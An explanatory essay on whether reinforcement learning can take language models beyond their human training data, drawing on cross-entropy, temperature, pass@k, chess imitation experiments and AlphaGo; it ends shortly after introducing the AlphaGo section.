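# Can reinforcement learning take generative models beyond human data? The argument and the evidence from AlphaGo

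## What would it mean for a model to exceed human data?

Generative models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn by imitating text that people wrote. Some people think these models can therefore only average that text. Others think that a model that has learned the whole distribution of human text, and then trains by reinforcement learning, can produce things no person has produced. They cite AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned Go from human games, then played against itself, and in 2016 beat one of the world's best players.

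### Learning from text

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then adds it to the text and repeats.

A small example will serve for most of what follows. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77. Suppose that the question turns up often in a model's training text, and that half of the people who answer it write 78, because they count 1 as a prime. Another 30% write 77, 15% forget the 2 and write 75, and 5% lose the 19 and write 58. (These proportions are invented, and the example treats each number as one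 token.)

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over the text. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

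$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

If the model gives 77 a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20 wherever the text reads 77 (using natural logarithms). If it gives 78 a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 wherever the text reads 78. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Over many copies of the question, the average loss is lowest, at 1.14, when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. A model that put 91% on 77, the correct answer, and 3% on each of the others would average 2.48, so further pretraining would shift probability back towards 78.

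That makes pretraining sound dumber than it is. To predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is", a model needs a little arithmetic, and Jurafsky and Martin give similar examples that call for facts about flowers or the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A model that predicts well across the whole web has picked up a great deal. The product is the *base model*, which here means the model as it stands before any reinforcement learning. (Developers often add some training on example instructions and responses first.)

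Sampling also has a setting called *temperature*. At 1, sampling follows the model's probabilities. Lower values favour the likely tokens more heavily. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of 78 rises from 50% to 68%, and the share of 77 falls from 30% to 25%. At 0.1, the model outputs 78 about 99% of the time. Low temperature picks out the most common answer, which is wrong here. If most writers had got the sum right, the same setting would have removed the others' mistakes.

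### Learning from reward

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model acts and receives a number, called the *reward*, that scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the model's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its next move or word in a given situation, so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For a Go program, the situation is the board and the action is a move. For a language model, as Lambert explains, the usual setup treats the prompt as the situation and the entire answer as a single action, with one reward at the end. Classical RL starts from a random policy, whereas a language model starts from the policy it learned in pretraining, which in the example is the 50/30/15/5 split.

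In RL, the model gets only a score for an answer it generated itself, whereas in pretraining it gets the actual next token from a human text, whether or not it predicted that token correctly.

For many tasks, people have to judge the model's answer, or a second model has to predict their judgement. Arithmetic and programming allow a simpler *verifiable reward*, which a computer calculates by checking the answer. For the primes question, a short program extracts the final number from the answer and returns 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests. In Lambert's example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers has to pass several tests, one of which is returning 55 for the input 10.

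The model then samples several answers to each question, the algorithm shifts the policy towards the ones that passed, and the process repeats, often many times over the same questions. With 16 samples of the primes question, about five will be 77, and the update makes whatever led to those five more likely. After enough rounds the model may output 77 on 99% of attempts, which lowering the temperature could not have achieved because 78 is still the most common answer in its pretraining text.

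Two weaknesses of this loop matter for the dispute. First, the check looks only at the final answer, so a model that leaves out 2 and 13 and wrongly includes 15 still arrives at 77 and collects the full reward. Second, if none of the sampled answers is correct, every reward is zero and the update has no correct answer to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems where this happens are the ones at the edge of a model's ability, where it most needs something new to learn from.

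In *self-play*, a model gets its experience by playing games, or setting and solving tasks, against itself or its earlier versions, instead of working through tasks that people prepared. This works well in Go because copies of one program can take both sides, the rules decide who won, the games never run out, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner does. In arithmetic, one copy of the model might pose questions, for example about the primes below 50, and another might answer them while a program checks the results. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* calls AlphaGo the cleanest worked example of self-play together with search and learning from experience. The equivalent for an essay or a research question is much less obvious.

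### Outperformance, novelty and expansion

The claim that a model "exceeds human data" could mean any of three things, and people on both sides of the argument switch between them.

The first is *outperformance*: the model does better than the people who made its data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the model's average score over a set of test inputs beating that of the best single contributor, which is a good deal stricter than beating the typical contributor. The primes question alone could never show outperformance, because anyone who knows that 1 isn't prime gets 77 every time, and the model can at best match them. But suppose everyone makes occasional mistakes on a test of 100 sums, and the best contributor gets 85 right. A model that gets 95 right outperforms them all. This requires neither new answers nor a new ability, since people may already have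 written down all 95 answers, and the base model may already have given each of them one time in ten.

Showing that a model outperforms the people in its training data requires comparing its scores or ratings with theirs on the same tasks. Those people may not be very good. A chess model trained on beginners' games could beat all of those beginners and still lose to any master. Web data, by contrast, includes experts in nearly everything, and nobody can list them, so researchers have to compare models trained on it with the best people available instead.

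In the second sense, *novelty*, the model produces an output that appears nowhere in the human record. Novelty alone is very easy to achieve. If a base model is asked to explain the primes question to a lighthouse keeper in three sentences, the sentences will almost certainly be new, even if they give the wrong answer, 78. In chess, Zhang and colleagues note that there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, so after about move 15 a model will usually face positions that its training games don't cover. A blunder on move 30 may well occur in a position nobody has ever seen, but that doesn't make it a better move.

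People want output that is both novel and good. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, bases his criticism of generative AI on this requirement in a speech covered by The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He repeats an old joke about a research paper whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good. In his account, generative AI lacks a way to evaluate its output. A model that only generates will sometimes produce something valuable, but without a test to identify it, the result is lost. Sutton doesn't extend the criticism to AlphaGo, where winning or losing tests the moves, or to language models that work with proof checkers or run their own code. His position partly supports each side of the dispute, and the answer depends heavily on whether "generative model" means a model that only imitates or one that also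 has a source of reward.

Establishing that a model's output is new requires a search of existing work, but failing to find a precedent doesn't prove that none exists. A text search catches repeated wording fairly well but can easily miss a known idea in new words or a proof in an obscure journal, so specialists' judgement counts for more with scientific results. Showing that the output is any good requires separate evidence, such as a proof check, an experiment or a won game.

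The third sense is *expansion*: after RL, the model solves problems that the base model could not solve with any feasible number of attempts. This compares the model with its own earlier state, not with people. If a small base model fails an old olympiad problem ten thousand times in a row and solves it after RL, that is expansion. But the solution is not novel, because it has been in print for decades, and the model may still be far worse at mathematics than the people whose solutions it read. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) contrast expansion with "efficiency improvement", meaning more reliable success on problems that the base model could already solve. The move from 30% to 99% on the primes question is an efficiency improvement.

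That definition needs the word "feasible" because a model almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually produce nearly any answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce the answer, given an astronomical number of tries. The formal definition that Zhai and colleagues use allows unlimited attempts, which, taken literally, would leave RL with almost nothing to add. In practice they sample 64 attempts per problem, and some such limit is unavoidable.

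The importance of the sampling budget depends on how rare the correct answer is. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing a correct answer, and it seems fair to say that the base model could already solve the problem. When $p$ is one in a billion, that chance falls to about one in a million. If RL then makes the model produce the answer routinely, describing the change as merely a gain in efficiency would be correct in theory but not in practice. No sharp line separates these cases, so any claim that RL does or doesn't expand what a model can do is relative to a number of attempts.

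Ordinary accuracy scores are a poor measure of whether training has expanded the set of problems a model can solve. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, which could happen in two ways. The base model may have solved every problem 30% of the time, and training made it twice as reliable. Or it may have always solved 30 of every 100 problems and never the other 70, and training added 30 new ones.

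The more telling measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, compared between the base and trained models at a large $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* explains how to interpret the comparison. If the trained model does better on single attempts but no better at large $k$, RL has mainly shifted probability among answers the base model could already produce. If it solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts, RL has expanded the range of problems the model can solve. Lucky guesses can distort pass@k in mathematics, because wrong reasoning can reach the right number over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read some of the successful solutions by hand. Code is less susceptible because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck.

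Taken literally, the averaging view rules out outperformance and leaves little room for valuable novelty. The opposing view requires valuable novelty that is due at least partly to RL, but it doesn't strictly require expansion. For example, a base model might assign a tiny but workable probability to a proof that nobody has written. If RL only made that proof likely enough to turn up, the proof would still be new.

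## Does a generative model average the text it was trained on?

The best-known version of the averaging argument comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) compares a language model to an image file that saves space by discarding detail. When a program restores a missing pixel in such a file, it averages the pixels nearby, and Chiang argued that ChatGPT does the same with text. If a user asks for a description of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, ChatGPT treats the subject and the style as two points and generates the text that lies between them. Chiang also pointed out that GPT-3, the model ChatGPT grew out of, got only about 10% of five-digit additions and subtractions right, even though the web contains plenty of explanations of carrying the 1.

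People have continued to make this claim since GPT-3. In January 2026 the actor Ben Affleck said on Joe Rogan's podcast that writing from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is bad because "by its nature it goes to the mean, to the average", a remark transcribed in Siegler's *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI*. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* quotes a more academic version from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2023 that models operate over "fossilized" outputs of human language. Such sceptics expect further development to produce better approximations of what people already know, but not to go beyond it.

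The strongest version of the argument is that a model loses detail because it is much smaller than the text it learns from. It keeps what many writers repeat, and the first material it loses is what only a few experts wrote. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a technical version, in which both of the standard loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy, push a model towards the mean of its data and smooth out the finer variation.

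Chiang concedes that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. So a model that is short of space may learn a rule that also covers sums nobody has written down. GPT-3 mostly hadn't learned such rules, but much smaller models have since got a lot further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Given 16 attempts per problem, even its base version found the right answer to at least 94% of a set of grade-school word problems.

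### The mean, the distribution and the likeliest answer

Take the question "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" Suppose that 60% of the people who answer it online write 100°C, 30% write something vague such as "a good bit lower", and 10%, who know about air pressure, write about 70°C, which is correct. (The proportions are again invented, and the vague answer counts as 85°C where the arithmetic needs a number.)

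A model that trains on squared error outputs a single number, $x$, and training moves $x$ to wherever the average squared distance from the writers' answers is smallest:

$$0.6(x-100)^2 + 0.3(x-85)^2 + 0.1(x-70)^2$$

The minimum is at the mean, $0.6 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 85 + 0.1 \times 70 = 92.5$. Nobody wrote 92.5°C, and it's wrong. Training this way does average the data, which is why image models trained this way tend to produce blurry images.

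As with the primes question, cross-entropy instead pulls a language model towards the proportions in the text, which here are 60/30/10. These proportions are still a mean in a sense. If we write each person's answer as a row of three numbers, with a 1 for the answer they gave and a 0 for the others, the expert's row is (0, 0, 1) and the average of all the rows is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). But this mean is the entire distribution, so it still includes the expert's answer. Sampling then picks one token, and no token lies halfway between "100" and "70".

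What the user sees depends on how the program draws from the distribution, and on what text comes before the question:

| Procedure | Output |
|---|---|
| Mean (squared error) | 92.5°C, which nobody wrote |
| Random sample at temperature 1 | 100°C six times in ten, the vague answer three times, 70°C once |
| Likeliest answer (temperature near 0) | 100°C every time |
| Random sample after an expert context | 70°C about two times in three |

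The last row also assumes that a passage about vapour pressure comes before 80% of the expert answers, 10% of the vague ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Among answers that follow such a passage, the expert's share is $0.08/(0.08+0.03+0.012)$, or 66%, and the share of 100°C falls to 10%. A model that predicts text well has to reproduce that shift, because its loss covers those contexts too. A prompt that reads like the start of an expert's explanation can therefore produce an answer that a bare question usually doesn't, though at best it recovers what the expert would have written.

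The case in the third row also occurs in practice. TruthfulQA is a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 sampled answers lowered every model's accuracy on it, because the models gave the misconception most often.

Real models never quite reach the lowest possible loss, so it matters how much variety they can lose on the way. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For the people answering the Everest question, this is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. For a model that always outputs 100°C, it is 1. They prove that the model's figure, $C(q)$, can differ from the human one, $C(p)$, by no more than the square root of the model's excess loss, meaning its cross-entropy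 minus the lowest achievable:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

If the excess loss is 0.01, the model's figure must lie between 0.36 and 0.56, so the model can't have collapsed onto one answer. The guarantee weakens quickly with length, though, because excess loss adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token essay has an excess of 5. The bound is the square root of that, which is more than 2, so it rules out nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

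Their experiments are more informative about real models. They further trained four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some of the models started out more varied than people, and training on human solutions reduced their variety towards the human level. If imitation inherently produced averages, more imitation should have narrowed the outputs in every case.

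### How similar model outputs are

But Affleck's complaint is about what chatbots produce, and some evidence supports it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and reports results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses to one request exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

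For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that random pairs of responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests, so they have little reason to be similar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. In the original data, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate expected from responses with different ideas, so the responses are unusually similar, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

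Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. In their test of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time included a river. The missing baseline matters for the averaging argument because people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, and the models may have exaggerated that habit or copied it at its true frequency.

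Context made a difference here, as in the last row of the table. One measure of variety counts the independent directions in which the embeddings of all the models' responses vary. It rose from 44 to 120 when the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The effect was smaller when measured by ideas. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

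### Where the sameness comes from

Deployed models go through several more stages of training after pretraining. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate a chosen set of example responses. In *preference training*, an algorithm moves the model towards responses that people, or other models standing in for people, rate more highly. The measurements only partly support the popular explanation that preference training makes chatbots bland.

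Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied Olmo 3's answers to 15 tasks were after each stage of training. In the version trained to reason at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety and preference training only another 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. Both kept little more than a third of the base model's variety, whereas versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

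The 62% loss probably has a lot to do with the data. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers, all generated by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Chiang proposed a test in 2023. The comparison with a blurry image would no longer apply if developers ever found a model's output good enough to train new models on. Developers now routinely train on such output, and in this case accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 56% to 93%. But the reasoning version also lost variety, much as Chiang's comparison predicts.

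Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct solutions, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. About 60% remained in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Stories lost 63% of their variety, yet a GPT model acting as judge chose them over the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. This is weak evidence about quality, because such a judge may well favor writing like that of the models it is judging, but it does suggest that outputs can become more alike without becoming worse.

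Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared base and tuned models more directly, by asking them to choose at random. GPT-4o, asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, gave 42 in 78% of calls. For three other families of models, they specified a distribution in the prompt, drew 200 answers, and measured the share of probability that ended up in the wrong place. This share was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones, so some of the error is present after pretraining and later training adds to it. Llama had reinforcement learning from human preferences and Mistral, according to its public description, did not, but the gap between base and tuned models was larger for Mistral. A Qwen base model sampled about as well after training on trillions more tokens, without instructions,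 as it had before.

Human preferences do add a push of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to "typicality bias", the tendency of raters to favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters judged a response more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. If that preference has weight $\alpha$ in the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the policy that training aims for is

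$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Where several responses are equally good, as with jokes, only the exponent $\gamma$ matters, and it works like a lower temperature. If raters couldn't tell which Everest answer was right and $\alpha$ equalled $\beta$, $\gamma$ would be 2, and the 60/30/10 split would become 78/20/2. If they recognised the expert's answer, the quality term would work against this shift. Training on human preferences had already made chatbots something other than predictors of internet text, as The New Atlantis argued in 2024, but where responses are equally good, it moves chatbots towards the most typical text.

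The tuned model can still produce much of the variety if it is prompted differently. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking once for, say, five jokes with their probabilities, instead of asking five times for one joke. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for a list of answers worked about as well.

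Opinion surveys give the clearest evidence of a gap between what models learn and what they output. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions in the role of 100 different Americans. In the combined results, 46% of the probability would have had to move to other answers to match the public's. When the researchers asked the same model directly how the public had answered, the error fell to 22%.

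Averaging is thus a poor description of what a language model learns, though it partly fits what a deployed model often outputs. Chiang's point about lost detail is harder to dismiss, because a survey question with five options doesn't test whether a model has kept a fact that only ten people wrote down. Whether an answer is rare or lost matters for reinforcement learning, because a reward can reinforce only answers that the model samples. An expert answer with a 10% probability will appear in most batches of 16 samples, but one that pretraining smoothed away may never appear.

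## Can a model that only imitates people outperform them?

A model that only imitates people can outperform them if they make different mistakes. For example, a model trained only to predict the moves of weak chess players can play better than any of them. Reinforcement learning is therefore not always the reason a model outperforms the people in its data.

### From an average to a vote

Zhang and colleagues worked out the conditions in an idealised setting. There are $k$ experts, and expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A random expert answers each question in the training data. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the cross-entropy loss brings the model to the average of the experts' probabilities:

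$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Each answer earns a reward, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of answers sampled from $f$ on a set of test questions. Outperformance, which they call *transcendence*, means a reward above the best expert's, $\max_i R(f_i)$. According to their Proposition 1, a faithful imitator never achieves this, because averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

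$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that samples from the combined distribution of several players' moves performs at their average level. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time.

A model that has learned only by imitating one player can outperform that player if its sampling temperature is lowered. Suppose that, in a position with seven legal moves, a player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of the six possible errors 10% of the time. (This happens if the player knows the best move but picks at random from all seven 70% of the time.) A model that imitates this player perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at 0.5. Near 0, it almost always plays the best move, because that is the player's most likely choice.

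Proposition 2 gives the general condition. A model outperforms its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would outperform that expert.

Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts. Suppose that one player finds the best move 40% of the time and blunders with the queen the other 60%, while another finds it 40% of the time and blunders with a rook the other 60%. Their average puts 40% on the best move and 30% on each blunder, so a model that picks the most likely move always finds the best one, even though each player usually misses it. The model does this by adding up probabilities, which lets it use answers that each expert gives only some of the time. If each player instead cast one vote for their most likely move, the best move would get no votes, because both players blunder more often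 than they find it.

When people make the same mistake, as with 78 in the primes question, the vote gives the wrong answer, and the model can then do worse than the people it imitates.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on human games from the chess site Lichess. They limited the players' ratings to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three points out of four.) The models received each game as a string of characters, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

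At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the propositions predict. The model with a cap of 1500 didn't exceed it at any temperature.

The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. In 100 games by the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. The model was still far from perfect, matching Stockfish's first choice of move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

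Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions common enough to compare, the moves of players with ratings up to 1500 were less spread out than those of weaker players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player isn't simply a 2000 player who makes random errors. Presumably many of the 1500 players make the same mistakes, and a vote can't remove mistakes that most voters share.

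Maia, a separate family of chess networks that imitate players at particular levels, shows a similar pattern. The version that learned from players rated around 1100 had a blitz rating of 1487 on Lichess, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). But the advantage disappears higher up. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that the version for players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of points short of them. In Go, networks that imitated top players' games got no further than the middle of the expert range on online servers. (AlphaGo also began with an imitator of strong human games.)

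Experiments by Jacob and colleagues point to a cause besides shared mistakes. Strong players look ahead, and a network that picks a move in a single pass seems to reproduce this badly. Jacob and colleagues added tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, to networks trained to imitate people. At some settings, the combination won more than 90% of its games against the network alone and also predicted the human players' moves more accurately. The model with a cap of 1500 may have suffered from both shared mistakes and a poor imitation of looking ahead.

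Lowering the temperature also improved several language models' scores on a reading-comprehension test, so the effect isn't specific to chess, although that test had no human contributors for the models to outperform. In longer answers, choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer, and methods such as power sampling try to correct for this. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

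### Pooling what different people know

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, which isn't how people write. Suppose that a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of questions about cryptography, and that a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. If they answered everything equally often, a faithful imitator would score 60% too. But if each of them writes 90% of the answers in their own field, the imitator's score is

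$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$$

The model beats both experts by 24 points at a temperature of 1, without any vote. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill selection* in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They prove that, with two experts, it is possible only if the expert who is more likely to write about a question is, on average, the one who answers it better.

They tested this with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about an invented world of people, places and occupations. In the test of voting, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small model, was trained on their paragraphs and answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. Voting works here even though most statements are false, because the false ones are spread over many answers. In the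 test of skill selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect.

The hardest questions combined facts from two experts. One expert might know a singer's home town and another might know that town's mayor, but neither could name the mayor of the singer's home town. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the separate facts and on 80,000 two-step examples that each lay within one expert's field. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the singer's home town, its accuracy rose above 60%.

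These answers are correct and none of the contributors knew them, so imitation produced a modest kind of novelty. Web text must contain a vast number of such pairs, where one specialist's result answers a question in another's field and neither has read the other. But both halves of each pair were already in the data, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery".

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

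A separate argument, which doesn't depend on the experts' mistakes cancelling out, is that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). His example is a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. To write a line, a person can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and put down 8,633, 89, 97. A model that has read only "8,633" has to factor the number to predict what comes next. He meant it as an illustration and didn't expect GPT to manage this with large primes.

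Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what researchers learned only by running an experiment. News reports describe events that the reporters didn't foresee. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who write case histories of a new disease without understanding it. They only have to note that the patient developed a fever, whereas a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably.

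The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical model that has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's notebook. Its loss would keep falling as it got better at working out how planets move, even after it understood their motion better than Brahe did.

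Models already predict the next token better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in web text. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every one of them. Hours of practice made little difference. Part of the gap probably comes from the odd way models divide text into tokens, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a system can predict tokens well and still plan poorly. Even so, the result rules out the simplest version of the ceiling, in which a model has nothing left to learn from the training task once it predicts as well as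 a person.

Some text also records the output of systems that are better than people. The web contains many games between chess engines, and predicting their moves well requires very strong chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested a favourable version of this idea in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, and trained a model with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. Without looking ahead, the model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because chess games quickly reach new ones.

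Against other chess programs, the same model had a rating of 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish it learned to imitate. Ratings against people and against programs aren't comparable. Imitation made the model stronger than most people but weaker than Stockfish. Its training data also gave a score for every legal move, whereas a game record on the web shows only the move played. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model without this training, reached 1755 against programs. Because the skill came from Stockfish, the case is better evidence that "human data" can contain superhuman chess than that a model can go beyond its data.

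### What training finds

Yudkowsky's argument is about what the loss rewards. Commenters on the essay objected that one can infer little from the lowest possible loss about how low a particular system can get. A model with limited size and computation per token may find a shortcut that predicts nearly as well as the real explanation, and then stop improving.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, came close to running the Brahe experiment. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely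 proportional to the square of the distance. Instead, they found a different, nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

The model's design contributed a lot to the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training. Their model learned the ellipses that Kepler had found in Brahe's data, and its internal activity encoded the dimensions of each orbit almost exactly. When they restricted the model to the two most recent positions, it encoded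 Newton's forces instead.

The model that had learned ellipses predicted better, because fitting a curve to 100 noisy points is more reliable than calculating a force from two. A lower loss therefore didn't mean that a model had learned the more fundamental law. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based model would cope with situations unlike its training data.

This suggests that training a model to predict Brahe's notebook would favor learning Kepler's laws, which Brahe himself never found. It is less clear that the model would learn Newton's law of gravitation. Both simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and Newton's law could not improve on predictions made with Kepler's. Real planets stray slightly from their ellipses, so learning about forces would help a sufficiently accurate model predict their positions, but neither team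 tested this.

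## How did AlphaGo get past the human games it learned from?

AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong amateur players. DeepMind then added reinforcement learning through self-play and a tree search before every move. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far stronger.

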